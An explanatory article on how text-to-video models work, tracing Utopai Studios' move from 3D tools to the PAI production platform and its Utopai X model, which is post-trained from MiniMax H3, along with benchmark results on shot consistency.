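# Utopai Studios' PAI production platform and Utopai X video model

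## How AI makes video, and why a film is harder than a clip

On 30 September 2026, Utopai Studios, a film and television company in Mountain View, California, launched a rebuilt version of its production software, PAI, with Utopai X, its built-in video model. Filmmakers use PAI to plan shots, generate footage, review takes and manage revisions. Utopai made Utopai X by further training MiniMax H3, a publicly downloadable video model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. TV Tech's *Utopai Studios Launches New PAI and Utopai X to Advance Production Intelligence* (2026) reported that Utopai X ranked second in the world at launch on a leaderboard based on blind votes.

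### How a video model works

A text-to-video model turns a written description, the prompt, into video. Working directly on pixels would take too much computation. Five seconds of footage at 832 by 480 pixels and 16 frames a second contain about 96 million colour values, and footage at cinema resolutions contains many times more. Developers therefore first train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses video into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent representation, and a decoder expands it back into frames. A common arrangement replaces each block of 8 by 8 pixels across four frames with 16 numbers, which reduces the 96 million values to about 2 million. Compression loses some fine detail, which is one likely reason small lettering and distant faces often come out badly.

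A second network, the generator, works entirely on the compressed version. During training it receives real video with random noise mixed in. If x is the compressed clip, ε is the noise and t is a number between 0 and 1, the mixture is (1 − t)x + tε, which is clean video at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network receives the mixture, t and a caption, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the clip to the noise. To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise and takes a series of small steps in the opposite direction, using a new prediction from the network at each step. The decoder then turns the result into frames. This method is the flow-matching form of diffusion. *Ovi* (2025), a paper on an open model for video with sound, lists it among the features that the vast majority of recent systems share.

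Another shared feature is the diffusion transformer, which cuts the compressed video into small patches and compares every patch with every other, so the position of a hand in the first second can influence its position in the fourth. It cleans up all the frames of a clip together, which keeps motion within the clip coherent. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches, so a clip twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. *Omni-Customizer* (2026) attributes the current generation of strong video and audio models to the move from an older design, the U-Net, to this architecture.

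A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the transformer uses as it removes noise. Many systems strengthen the prompt's effect by making two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference between them. Because a description such as "a woman of forty with short dark hair" fits millions of faces, users also add reference images, which the software encodes and supplies alongside the text. In the simplest case, the image becomes the first frame. Newer models accept several kinds of reference at once. MiniMax illustrates H3 with a prompt that takes a camera movement from one video, a character from an image and a singing voice from an audio file.

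A video model can generate sound together with the picture, or a separate model can add sound to the finished silent video. In the joint approach, which H3 uses, one transformer removes noise from compressed video and compressed audio side by side. Wei, Han and colleagues (2026), in *MSAVBench*, tested both approaches on scripts of two to 15 shots. One of their measures was word error rate, the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words in the scripted dialogue. Five commercial systems scored between 0.49 and 0.75. Four combinations of a silent video model and a dubbing model scored between 1.00 and 7.55, which means at least as many errors as words. The comparison somewhat favours joint generation, because the dubbing model, HunyuanFoley, specialises in sound effects. But the open model JavisDiT++ also scored 1.00, although it generates picture and sound together.

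### Base models, post-training, open weights and agents

Training a large video model from scratch takes enormous amounts of footage and computing power, so many developers start with someone else's model, called the base model, and train it further. This further training, called post-training, uses either selected examples of the footage they want or human preferences. To collect preferences, developers have people compare pairs of outputs and choose the one they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they chose.

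Making a video model more consistent between shots can make it follow the prompt less closely. *UEC-Bench* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared five research systems for multi-shot video with the base models they were built on. HoloCine scored 96.4 out of 100 for consistency between shots, up from its base model's 75.7, but its score for following the prompt fell from 82.6 to 65.7. Only StoryMem improved on both measures. Most of the systems also changed how the model handles multiple shots, so the differences do not come from extra training alone.

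An outside company needs access to a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to post-train it. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for download. MiniMax said it opened H3's weights partly to allow customised versions. Open weights still come with a licence, which may limit who can use them and for what, and developers seldom release the training data with them.

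An agent is a language model that plans steps and calls other programs to carry them out. *EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents EntityMem, a system that uses several agents to make video with recurring characters. One agent reads the script and decides which characters, places and objects need a reference picture. Another writes the prompt for each picture, has an image model produce several candidates, and picks the best. A third checks the chosen picture for missing limbs or see-through clothing and orders a retry if it finds either. A fourth plans where each character stands in each shot. The video model runs only after these steps, with the approved pictures as references.

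### From script to finished film

A film production begins with a screenplay, which the director and crew divide into scenes and then into shots. A shot is one uninterrupted piece of footage between two cuts. They list the characters, costumes and props that each shot needs, and often test the plan with storyboards or rough animation. On set they film several attempts, or takes, of each shot. The editor chooses among the takes, trims them and puts them in order. Specialists then finish the sound, colour and visual effects, and the company delivers the film in the formats that cinemas or broadcasters require. The crew also returns to earlier steps when plans change, since rewriting a scene can make finished shots useless.

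Continuity is the agreement between shots in faces, costumes, places, props, light and events. Crews rarely film in story order, so a script supervisor notes details such as which hand held the glass and how far the candle had burned. On a physical set, much of this continuity is automatic because the same actors and furniture are there from shot to shot. A video model has no set and starts every run from fresh noise, so it generates anew any details that the prompt and references leave open.

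Continuity also means changing a character's appearance when the plot requires it. A coat torn in one scene should stay torn in the next but be whole in a flashback to an earlier time. *FilmWorld* (2026), which presents an agent system for turning novels into films, treats these changes as something a film generator has to get right. The level of accuracy needed depends on the stage of work. Participants in the study behind *PrevizWhiz* (2026), a tool for planning shots with rough 3D scenes and generated video, did not think exact props were essential in a preview, though the paper adds that exact props may become important in real production.

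The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026), says a 90-minute feature has hundreds or even thousands of shots. With that many shots, even a low failure rate makes a flawless film unlikely. At an assumed five seconds a shot, 90 minutes is 5,400 ÷ 5 = 1,080 shots. If each shot matched its neighbours 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 11 shots would fail, and the chance of no failures would be 0.99¹⁰⁸⁰, or about 1 in 50,000. For an even chance of a flawless film, each shot would need to match about 99.94% of the time.

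Several of these assumptions are crude. Shots vary widely in length, and the 99% is only an illustration. Failures also cluster, because a bad reference picture of a costume can spoil a whole scene without affecting the next. Clustering doesn't change the average of 11 failures, but it makes a flawless film less improbable than the calculation suggests. On the other hand, matching only the neighbouring shots is too low a standard, since a kitchen that returns after forty minutes has to match as well. The largest simplification is that nobody fixes anything. If a reviewer caught every failure and generated the shot again, the film would need about 1,091 takes on average, only 11 more than the minimum. The main effort would be examining every shot closely enough to notice a changed collar.

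Clip length adds to the difficulty. H3 generates at most 15 seconds at a time. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems, nine of which can generate 15 seconds natively. A 90-minute film would take at least 360 runs at that length, or 180 if a model could generate 30 seconds at a time. Even with the three-minute videos that Utopai Studios (2026) announced in April for an earlier version of PAI, the film would have to be joined from 30 pieces. A single clip can hold several shots, and the model has some chance of keeping them consistent because it generates them together. A new run carries over only what the user or the surrounding software supplies from earlier ones.

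### Which failures researchers have measured

Huang and colleagues gave their 14 systems scripts that specify every shot, its timing, its camera position and the transition to the next. Their main test uses 250 scripts for videos of four or eight seconds. Software then finds the cuts and compares recurring people, things and places on either side of them. These are the consistency scores, out of 100, for five commercially developed models:

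| Model | Developer | Characters and objects | Backgrounds | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 94.1 | 86.1 | 78.3 |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 93.1 | 88.6 | 65.3 |
| Kling 3.0 | Kuaishou | 92.0 | 85.8 | 58.6 |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 91.3 | 88.7 | 57.9 |
| Sora 2 Pro | OpenAI | 91.3 | 82.5 | 57.9 |

The models' scores differ most on faces. Face scores are not strictly comparable with those for objects and backgrounds, because a face-recognition program measures faces while a vision-language model rates the other two, and a score of 65 does not mean that 65% of faces match. Still, the 20-point gap between the best and worst models on faces is large, in videos of eight seconds or less. A cruder failure to keep characters consistent appears in *Vertigo Vertigo* (2026), an AI reconstruction of Alfred Hitchcock's film, where the model occasionally changed a main character beyond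 recognition and added unknown figures who walk in and out of doors.

Huang and colleagues found that attractive pictures were a poor guide to overall performance. Across the 14 systems, the rank correlation between the aesthetic score and the overall result was only 0.08. Directing the camera was also harder than producing an attractive image. The systems scored 73.6 out of 100 when the script specified a static camera and 26.6 when it specified a tracking shot. When asked for a dissolve, in which one image fades into the next, they produced one 28.5% of the time.

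Less obviously, rooms and props can also change between shots, because no prompt describes everything in view. Hu and colleagues had agents list everything visible in 1,600 generated videos and look for changes that the story and camera work didn't explain. A plain sofa gained a pattern, and a washroom's wall and mirror changed between shots. In a video from StoryMem, the best of the eight models overall, a man wore glasses in the second shot but not in the fourth, though no prompt had mentioned them. StoryMem made 74% fewer such errors than its base model for things the prompt specified, but only 51% fewer for things it didn't.

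Given these results, the 99% per shot above looks optimistic for the models tested. In StoryMem's videos, 5.5% of the specified characters, places and objects changed without reason at least once. The scripts name about 22 of them for an average episode of five shots, so roughly one goes wrong in every 25 seconds of video. Some of those errors are small, and all eight models belong to the older Wan family or build on it, so newer models such as H3 may do better.

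Consistency also depends on how long a character, object or place is absent. He and colleagues assembled 140 episodes with 2,491 shots, in which the gap between appearances can be as long as 48 shots, and found that existing systems became much less consistent as the gap grew. Some characters never returned. StoryMem showed 84.9% of the character appearances that the script called for, while EntityMem, with its approved reference pictures, showed 96.7%. EntityMem did no better than StoryMem with props, and it scored slightly lower on how closely they matched their descriptions, 0.601 against 0.618.

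These measurements can be misleading. Many earlier ones convert images into lists of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. *VideoMemory* (2026), for instance, compares the middle frame of each shot with the middle frame of the first shot. A model that draws bland, generic faces can do well on such a test. In one episode that He and colleagues examined, EntityMem and StoryMem had almost the same face similarity, 0.883 and 0.875. But a language model that judged whether pairs of faces showed the same character accepted 71% of EntityMem's pairs and none of StoryMem's. Hu and colleagues found that the consistency measure from VBench, a widely used test suite, had a −0.25 correlation with human ratings of the same videos, compared with 0.76 for one version of their own method.

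Adding shots hurts some systems more than others. When Wei and colleagues went from scripts of one to four shots to scripts of 11 to 15, the overall score of Seedance 2.0 fell from 77.7 to 76.0, while that of LongLive, an open model for long video, paired with HunyuanFoley, fell from 66.1 to 41.6. The best commercial systems lose little at around a dozen shots. It is much less certain that this holds for a feature film, because the longest episode in EntityBench has 50 shots, less than a twentieth of the 1,080 in the example.

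## From 3D environments to long AI video, 2022 to June 2026

Utopai Studios started in 2022 as Cybever, a maker of software for building 3D environments. Its founders, Cecilia Shen and Jie Yang, met at X, Google's laboratory for speculative technology, where Yang was a research lead and software engineer. According to Forbes' *Meet The 25-Year-Old Vying To Become Hollywood’s First AI Movie Mogul* (2026), Shen was born in China and grew up in Toronto. She dropped out of the University of Waterloo during the pandemic and worked on AI for the Royal Bank of Canada before joining X. There she worked on Mineral, a project on robotics and sustainability in farming, according to a profile titled *Cybever Co-Founder & CEO Cecilia Shen*. She was about 21 when the company began. Shen became chief executive and Yang chief technology officer. Utopai also counts Zijian He, its chief scientific officer,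 as a co-founder, although Forbes mentions only Shen and Yang.

### What the 3D environments were for

Cybever's first customers were game developers. Artists usually model a game's buildings, rocks and trees one by one and position them by hand. Cybever's launch announcement, *Bridging Creativity and Technology*, offered AI-made 3D models to developers with tight budgets. In September 2024 Cybever (2024) announced a public test of a broader tool that let users turn a sketch into a 3D preview and then edit the terrain and weather. Shen said the software would find suitable existing objects, put them in sensible positions and "eventually" generate new ones, which suggests that generation was the least finished of the three functions.

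Film crews use similar environments for previsualization, or previz, a rough animated version of a scene that helps the director plan the shoot. 爱范儿's *AI 视频榜全球第二，藏着一家新影视公司的野心* (2026) traces the company's research from environments for games and previz to camera planning, then to software that turned previz into finished-looking video.

This method is appealing because a 3D scene stores the coordinates of every object and the position and focal length of the virtual camera, so geometry determines the picture. An object of height H at distance Z from a lens of focal length f makes an image of height fH/Z on the sensor. With a 35 mm lens, a person 1.8 metres tall who stands 6 metres away makes an image 10.5 mm high, which fills 44% of a sensor 24 mm high. If the camera moves 3 metres closer, the person doubles in size and fills 88%. A lamp of the same height that starts 9 metres away grows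 by only half. A video model given only a text prompt must imitate these relationships from its training footage, and it can get them wrong.

In a previz-to-video system, the software first renders the 3D scene as rough footage, often plain grey shapes or a depth map, in which the brightness of each point shows its distance from the camera. The video model then adds surfaces, light and faces. One method starts the noise-removal process from the previous section at t = 0.6, with a mixture of 40% rough footage and 60% noise, rather than at t = 1, with pure noise. Large shapes are still recognizable through that much noise, so they stay in place while the model generates new fine detail. Adding more noise allows the model to improve the picture more, but also makes it more likely to shift objects out of place. Another method is to train the model to accept a depth map as an extra input. It isn't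 clear from 2025 press coverage which method Cybever used.

Two shots of a kitchen from opposite sides then come from the same 3D kitchen, so the window stays on the same wall. The layout also gives the model an exact camera path, which should help with tracking shots, a weak point of the systems that Huang and colleagues tested. It helps much less with faces, because the grey figures have none, so a filmmaker still needs reference images for them. Someone also has to build and animate the rough scene, though Cybever's tools could shorten that work. By March 2025 the company wanted to automate the layout, objects, lighting and preview images, according to its summary of Forbes' *Cybever Bets On AI To Reshape 3D World Creation* (2025).

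### From toolmaker to film studio

On 26 August 2025 Cybever became Utopai Studios, a name that combines "utopia" and "AI". It closed the test version of its 3D tool and announced that it would make its own films and series. Forbes puts the software business's revenue at $750,000 in 2024 and an estimated $7.5 million in the first half of 2025. Shen thought that selling tools would never make the company as large as she wanted. A studio that owns a film gets a share of every sale rather than a toolmaker's fee, but it also bears the loss if the film doesn't sell.

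The new studio needed people who knew how to make and sell films. Barraclough reported in *Utopai Studios Launches With Historical Epic ‘Cortés’ and Sci-Fi Series Project ‘Space’* that Marco Weber, an independent producer who had been Cybever's acting chairman, would run it as co-chief executive with Shen. The studio's first project was *Cortés*, two 100-minute films about the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The screenwriter, Nicholas Kazan, had been trying to get the story made for more than 30 years. The second was an eight-episode science fiction series with the working title Project "Space", later *Space Nation*. K5 International, a film sales company, formed a joint venture with Utopai to sell all of Utopai's productions. Opsis, a previsualization company that had worked on *Game of Thrones*, agreed to combine its planning process with Utopai's video generation.

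The business case depended on low costs. Shen told Forbes that a film like *Cortés* would need 30 to 40 people, about ten of them in creative roles and the rest in technical support. Forbes estimated that each of the two productions could cost less than $10 million.

The announcement came with a sales figure of $110 million. The earliest report of that figure appears to be a Forbes article from August 2025, which Utopai Studios republished on its website. The headline presents the sum as revenue, and the text says Utopai had "booked" roughly that much across global territories from *Cortés* and the series. Barraclough's exclusive on the same launch gives no total. World Screen's *AI Tech Startup Rebrands as Utopai Studios* gives none either, but reports that Utopai had presold both projects.

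The $110 million therefore refers to film and television rights. In a presale, a distributor or broadcaster agrees to buy the right to show an unfinished work in its territory. The buyer typically pays most of the price on delivery, and the producer can borrow against the contract until then. Software sales could not account for the figure, which is almost 15 times Forbes's estimate of the company's revenue for the first half of that year.

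In May 2026 Forbes described the same sum more cautiously, estimating that the two productions could bring in as much as $110 million combined if the producers deliver them. That is an upper estimate of future sales, a much weaker claim than "booked" revenue. Forbes names two buyers of international rights, Globo in Brazil and ZDF Studios in Germany, but not what they agreed to pay, so it is unclear how much of the total is covered by signed contracts.

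Utopai would get only part of the money in any case. Weber left in January 2026 to start Ex Machina Studios and took *Space Nation* with him. Utopai remained co-producer and technology provider, with a percentage of the profits.

### The first PAI, March and April 2026

Utopai used PAI on its own film and television projects before offering it to others. *Utopai Studios opens access to PAI long-form AI video model* (Shabanov, 2026) dates the public release to 5 March 2026. With that release, the company returned to selling tools, just over six months after Shen had turned away from doing so. A copy of the article credited to its publisher, TestingCatalog, also invites readers to join a waitlist, so access may not have been immediate for everyone.

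PAI debuted in March, although Utopai wrote in June of its "April debut" and TV Technology's *Utopai Studios Launches Pai 2.0, Cinematic Storytelling AI System* repeated that date. When Utopai announced new features on 14 April, it called them an update to PAI, so PAI must already have existed. Forbes also reported on 21 May what PAI had earned in its first 60 days. Sixty days from 5 March ended on 4 May, but the update had been available for only 36 days, since 15 April, when Forbes published its report. Utopai seems to have dated the April debut from the update.

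The March version could make videos up to one minute long with as many as 16 shots. With an ordinary clip generator, users had to write a prompt for each clip, supply the same reference pictures every time and join the clips in an editing program. PAI kept the characters, places and earlier instructions in one session. Users could ask in plain language for a different performance or camera angle, and Utopai said they could revise single frames or the whole video without starting again. The company also said PAI blocked requests for protected characters and public figures.

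Antoine Tardif, the head of the technology site Unite.AI, tried PAI with part of a screenplay and describes three main steps in *From Screenplay to Cinema*. PAI first picked out the characters, settings and main events and designed a cast, which he could adjust with written instructions. It then turned the script into a grid of storyboard pictures, which he could also change or reorder. Finally, a single command turned the storyboard into video. He gives the limit as 16 shots and nearly a minute, so he was probably using the March version.

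Tardif found that the characters remained recognisable and the settings consistent. But he doesn't report how many attempts he made, how many shots failed or how PAI compared with another product on the same script. His article is better evidence that the steps worked together than that the results were consistent enough for a film. His one specific complaint was that PAI could not read files from Final Draft, a widely used screenwriting program, or files in Fountain, an open script format. These files label scene headings, character names and dialogue. Without the labels, software has to infer what each line is, and may mistake a shouted word in capitals for the name of a new character.

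Neither Shabanov nor Tardif mentions a 3D layout. Tardif describes planning with storyboards. A storyboard picture shows one view of a room but not what is behind the camera. Some of Cybever's technology may have survived inside PAI, since Forbes called PAI a procedural content generation engine, one that builds content by rules, with character models that filmmakers could reuse between scenes. The company's own descriptions from the spring instead discuss characters, storyboards and reference images.

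On 15 April Utopai raised the maximum video length to three minutes in 4K, which it called an industry first. The update also improved the Story Agent, the part of PAI that helps keep details consistent between shots, scenes and edits. Users got more varied voices, better character likeness, unlimited editing and more ways to manage their assets. The longer limit left room for a complete short scene in one video. At the March limit, a three-minute conversation needed three separate videos, which the user had to match at the joins.

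Utopai suggested that professional crews could use PAI before a shoot to preview a scene's camera work and pacing, and afterwards to repair footage, change the lighting or an object, or produce a shot that would have been expensive to film. The company said that Hollywood productions were already using PAI this way, but named none of them. The best-known public example that spring was a much smaller project, an animated short that the basketball player James Harden released in April about his beard. The Ankler reported that a second short followed a few weeks later.

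### PAI 2.0

Utopai launched PAI 2.0 on 2 June with two modes. Easy Mode led the user through a fixed order of steps, from story and references to storyboard, clips and a final timeline. Pro Mode opened Canvas, a workspace that showed the story, reference images, storyboard and clips together. The user could work on any of them, whereas in the process Tardif described, each stage had followed the last. A user could also branch a project, for example to try a scene with two different costumes, and keep both versions.

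The new version could also produce several variants of an idea quickly and generate a two-by-two grid of keyframes for each 15-second segment of video. A keyframe is a still image that shows how a moment in the footage should look. A user could spot a wrong costume in the grid before generating the footage, which takes far more computation than stills. A 90-minute film would need 360 grids, or 1,440 images to check. Utopai Studios did not explain whether the four images in a grid showed successive moments or four options for the same moment.

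The company also promised "virtually limitless extension" in place of the three-minute limit. Extension usually means giving a video model the last frames of one segment as the starting point for the next. This makes the join smooth but also passes on mistakes. If a collar changes colour in the third segment, the fourth begins with the wrong colour. Given the mention of 15-second segments, April's three-minute videos may have been 12 shorter ones joined by software, though Utopai has not said so.

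Bolies wrote in *Utopai Studios Launches PAI 2.0 Generative Video Platform With Creative Agent* that PAI 2.0 produced 4K video natively, which would mean that the model itself generated all the detail. A 4K frame has four times as many pixels as one at 1080p, the usual high-definition format. By November 2026, the price list on Utopai Studios' *Production Assistive Intelligence* page offered video generation at up to 1080p and charged separately for enlarging it to 4K. The June version may have worked the same way.

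Utopai offered PAI 2.0 through monthly and annual subscriptions, with extra credits and custom plans for businesses. The launch announcement didn't include prices. Users of the first version had until 2 July to finish their projects, and Utopai matched their unused credits one for one in the new system.

By then, Utopai said, PAI had reached $11 million in annual recurring revenue. Companies usually calculate this measure by multiplying the current month's subscription income by 12, so the figure implies about $917,000 a month and does not mean that customers have paid $11 million. Forbes had published the same figure on 21 May, so it was not new at the June launch.

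It is less clear who was paying. Forbes attributed the whole amount to licences for "several production companies around the world", while Utopai credited demand from individual creators as well as studios and professional teams. One likely licensee is Huace, a large Chinese film and television producer that signed a deal with Utopai in April. If Forbes is right, most of the income depended on a few contracts, and losing one could reduce it sharply. Even so, $11 million a year was far more than Cybever's $750,000 in 2024, and it came from software, the business that Shen had considered too limited.

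### Which model made the pictures?

Utopai changed how it described the technology behind PAI during the spring. In a release from early 2026, it said it was building its own video generation model, designed for consistency and control. In April it attributed the new features to PAI's "next-generation model" and described its systems as proprietary. Neither announcement gave the model's size, design or training data, or named a base model.

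About a week before PAI 2.0, Utopai Studios described the product differently in its blog post *What Makes PAI Different From Other AI Filmmaking Tools*. The company said it had chosen not to build "another generation model". It called PAI an agent that planned the work, then sent each task to the best image, video or audio model available. It did not name the models or their makers, and in June it referred only to "advanced image and video generation models".

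The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Utopai may have had its own video model in March and later added others, or it may have been using "model" loosely for the whole system. The difference matters for judging the April statement that Utopai did not train its models on copyrighted material, because that statement does not cover the other companies' models to which PAI was sending work by late May.

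It also affects what PAI could do about consistency. EntityMem showed that an agent can help characters reappear when they should. But Utopai could not post-train another company's closed model to hold a face steady or follow a camera instruction. It could only improve the model's inputs and choose among its outputs.

### What a feature film still needed

PAI 2.0 had several capabilities that a professional crew would look for. In the May blog post, Utopai said that users could export their work to the editing programs Premiere Pro and DaVinci Resolve, and that the system remembered earlier decisions and applied changes to every frame they affected. It also promised that a character would look the same in scene forty as in scene one. Utopai published no measurements to support this, and the videos in Tardif's trial were limited to 16 shots, while a feature film can have more than a thousand.

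A production of that size also needs records. If a director approves a coat in March and changes it in May, someone has to find every shot with the coat, know which of those the director had already approved, and leave the flashbacks unchanged. Utopai's announcements up to June describe workspaces, assets and edits, but they don't mention an approval step, a breakdown of the props in each scene, or a log of the prompts behind each shot, which a crew would want if it had to remake a shot months later. All three appear on the product page for the platform Utopai launched in September.

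Relying on outside models was also risky for a film that takes a year or more to make. OpenAI had shut down its Sora video platform in April 2026, which also ended a $1 billion deal with Disney. If one of PAI's suppliers shut down its model, PAI could send work to another, but the replacement might draw the same character with a slightly different face halfway through the film. Utopai launched its own video model four months after arguing, in the May post, that video models were becoming a commodity and that the lasting value lay in the software above them.

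## From MiniMax H3 to Utopai X, July to September 2026

Much of what that video model, Utopai X, can do depends on choices that MiniMax made when it built H3, the base model.

MiniMax launched H3 on 31 July 2026 and published its main weights on 3 August, according to 智东西's *又一国产模型重磅开源！有声视频编辑全球第一，16家芯片及平台首日适配* (2026). By then, 16 chipmakers, software projects and cloud services supported it, including Huawei, AMD and Intel. The Decoder, in *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking*, reported that H3 ranked first in video editing and second in text-to-video on Artificial Analysis, the testing site that later ranked Utopai X. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which makes 30-second clips, on the same day but kept its weights private. In 智东西's test of H3 on a 15-second aerial shot, the snowy mountains and grassland looked fairly real, but a temple looked artificial.

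Before H3, MiniMax built two generations of video models, Hailuo 01 and Hailuo 02. Developers at that time usually treated animating a photograph, keeping a character's face and copying a camera movement as separate tasks, often with a separate model for each. For H3, MiniMax mixed these tasks from an early stage of training and described each one in ordinary language, so that users could combine them in ways no one had defined in advance. For most training items, MiniMax's software processed about 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models use, to produce a description of about 4,000 tokens.

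### From a request to a finished clip

H3 has three modules that run in sequence. H3-Context-IR prepares the request, H3-Base generates picture and sound, and H3-Regenerate-2K makes a larger version of the result.

H3-Context-IR is a chain of models on MiniMax's servers that turns the user's text, pictures, video and audio into one long, structured description of the intended clip. The model card MiniMax published with the weights includes an example description of a ten-second scene on the bridge of a starship. It divides the scene into two shots, with a cut at 4.5 seconds. It also gives the captain's age, hair and uniform, specifies the camera movement, and has separate entries for sound effects and music.

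Another example on the card edits a video of a man holding a lamb so that he speaks new lines. The description lists the man, the original video, its soundtrack and a recording of another voice, then labels what should happen to each. The man's appearance and the framing stay as they are, part of the background music carries over, and the recording serves only as a model for the voice.

The module may also fill in details that the user left out. This helps with a single clip, because H3-Base gets a complete description. In a film it could cause errors like the ones Hu and colleagues measured, since two requests for the same washroom might produce descriptions with different mirrors. Software that saved and reused the first description would avoid some of these errors.

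H3-Base generates clips of four to 15 seconds at 24 frames a second, by default at 768p (768 pixels on the shorter side). MiniMax published two versions. One accepts text and, optionally, a first frame, a last frame or both, so a user can supply the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. The other accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, with a limit of 12 files in total. The second version is more useful for continuity because a crew can supply approved pictures of a character, a costume and a room together.

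H3-Regenerate-2K enlarges video by running the H3 model again, with both the 768p clip and the original references as input. Most systems instead use a super-resolution network, which receives only the small clip and has to infer the missing detail. If a shop sign is 12 pixels high in the clip but fills one of the reference photographs, H3 can take the letters from the photograph rather than infer them from those 12 pixels.

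### Inside H3-Base

H3's video autoencoder turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels across four frames into 24 numbers. Each block contains 16 × 16 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the autoencoder compresses video 128-fold, compared with 48-fold for the common arrangement described earlier, which uses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

The transformer then groups the compressed positions in squares of two by two, which means that the width and height of the frame must be divisible by 32. An exact 16:9 frame 768 pixels high would be about 1,365 pixels wide, so 1,344 is a convenient size. A 15-second clip of that size shrinks as follows:

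| Stage | Time steps | Width | Height | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 360 | 1,344 | 768 | 371,589,120 |
| After compression | 90 | 84 | 48 | 362,880 |
| After grouping | 90 | 42 | 24 | 90,720 |

The number of time steps may be 91, because autoencoders of this type often encode the first frame separately. With 8-fold compression in width and height and the same grouping, the transformer would have to process 362,880 positions, about four times as many. This difference is probably what MiniMax means by a fourfold gain in effective sequence length. A quarter of the positions requires a sixteenth of the comparisons, about 8 billion per layer instead of 132 billion.

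Stronger compression also makes fine detail harder to restore. MiniMax trained an extra decoder to improve reconstruction, but its launch post still lists visual detail among the things later versions should improve.

A second autoencoder compresses each stereo audio channel from 32,000 samples a second to 40 tokens a second. Fifteen seconds of stereo sound therefore adds 15 × 40 × 2 = 1,200 positions to the sequence, or 1.3% of the total.

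The transformer has 33 billion parameters and processes text, references, video and sound as a single sequence through the same layers. The sound of a footstep can therefore depend on when the foot lands, and the picture can depend on the sound. The compressed video has one time step every sixth of a second, while each audio token covers a fortieth of a second, so the video decoder has to reconstruct the finer timing of lip movements within each step.

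H3 processes text with Qwen3-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that handles both language and images. H3 takes the numbers from Qwen's 50th layer rather than its final output, probably because the last layers are more specialised in predicting the next word. Reference pictures pass through both Qwen, which supplies information about what they show, and the video autoencoder, which preserves what they look like. Each reference also lengthens the sequence. A 15-second reference video at full size would roughly double the length and so quadruple the number of comparisons.

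About 13 billion of H3's 33 billion parameters are used for adaptive layer normalisation. For a number h inside the network, it calculates γ(t)h + β(t), where t is the noise level and γ and β are values the network has learned to produce. This lets the same layers work differently on nearly pure noise and on an almost finished picture. H3 has separate settings for video and sound. Since γ and β don't depend on the content of the clip, a server can calculate them once and store them. It then needs only the other 20 billion parameters in memory, which take up 40 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 66 gigabytes for the full model. Training the whole model further requires all 33 billion, and MiniMax published them for that purpose.

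With its published weights, H3 strengthens the prompt's effect in a single run at each step, instead of comparing two predictions. This halves the computation but complicates further training. The target in ordinary training on real footage doesn't include this strengthening, so a developer who simply continues that training may weaken the prompt's effect.

### What MiniMax did not publish

MiniMax kept H3-Context-IR and H3-Regenerate-2K on its own servers. It said that H3-Context-IR depends on several hosted models and services, and that it would release H3-Regenerate-2K when it was ready. The initial release also left out the code for sparse attention, a method that compares each position with only some of the others. MiniMax had used sparse attention in the final stage of training, but anyone who ran the initial release had to compute every comparison.

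This matters most at high resolution. If 2K means 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, a 15-second clip has 90 × 80 × 45 = 324,000 positions after grouping. The 768p clip that guides the second pass adds 90,720 more. Without sparse attention, the second pass would take about 21 times as many comparisons as the first.

An outside company could pay to use the two hosted modules through MiniMax's programming interface, but it would have to send MiniMax its descriptions, references and unfinished footage. MiniMax also screens the material automatically and acknowledges that its filters sometimes block acceptable content, which could be a problem for a war film. The company could instead build replacements. MiniMax published guides for writing the structured descriptions and said their quality was critical to the result. A company like Utopai, whose software already stores the screenplay and reference pictures,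 would be well placed to write its own descriptions.

### How developers post-train a video model

Developers have several post-training methods and often combine them. The simplest is fine-tuning on selected footage. The developer collects clips with the desired qualities, captions them and continues the original training on them. This training reduces the squared error ‖v − (ε − x)‖², where x is the clip, ε is the noise and v is the model's prediction.

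For a model of H3's size, the work is substantial but affordable. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each position. With 20 billion parameters and 92,000 positions, one 15-second clip needs about 6 × 20 billion × 92,000 = 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 28 seconds on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. A single pass over 100,000 clips (417 hours of footage) would take about 770 processor-hours. This estimate leaves out the comparisons between positions, which could raise the total to several thousand processor-hours. A company that rented 100 processors could finish in a few days.

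Training also takes a lot of memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter it updates, or 528 gigabytes for all of H3's transformer, which is more than the combined memory of six 80-gigabyte processors. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the memory needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to each large matrix. For a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 numbers, a correction of rank 32 has 2 × 32 × 5,000 = 320,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million.

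Fine-tuning trains the model on good footage but does not correct mistakes in the model's own output. It can also damage other abilities, which may be why HoloCine followed prompts less closely than its base model.

Human judgments of generated videos address the first problem. A reward model is a network trained to predict those judgments. If it gives two videos the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance. For the 2025 paper *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Jie Liu and colleagues collected about 182,000 annotated comparisons of videos from 12 models. Their annotators judged visual quality, motion and agreement with the prompt separately. Without that separation, an attractive but almost motionless clip can get a high score. A developer can use a reward model to choose the best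 of several outputs, select training footage, or guide further training.

Direct preference optimisation trains the video model on pairs of videos without using a reward model during training. For each pair, the software calculates how far the new model's prediction error has fallen below the base model's, both for the preferred video (d₁) and for the rejected one (d₂). Training then minimises −log σ(β(d₁ − d₂)), where σ is the function used above to turn a difference in scores into a probability, and β is a constant that controls how far the model can move from its base. In tests by Liu and colleagues, this method worked better than fine-tuning on selected videos. A known weakness is that d₁ − d₂ can grow because the error on the rejected video rises, even if the error on the preferred one doesn't fall.

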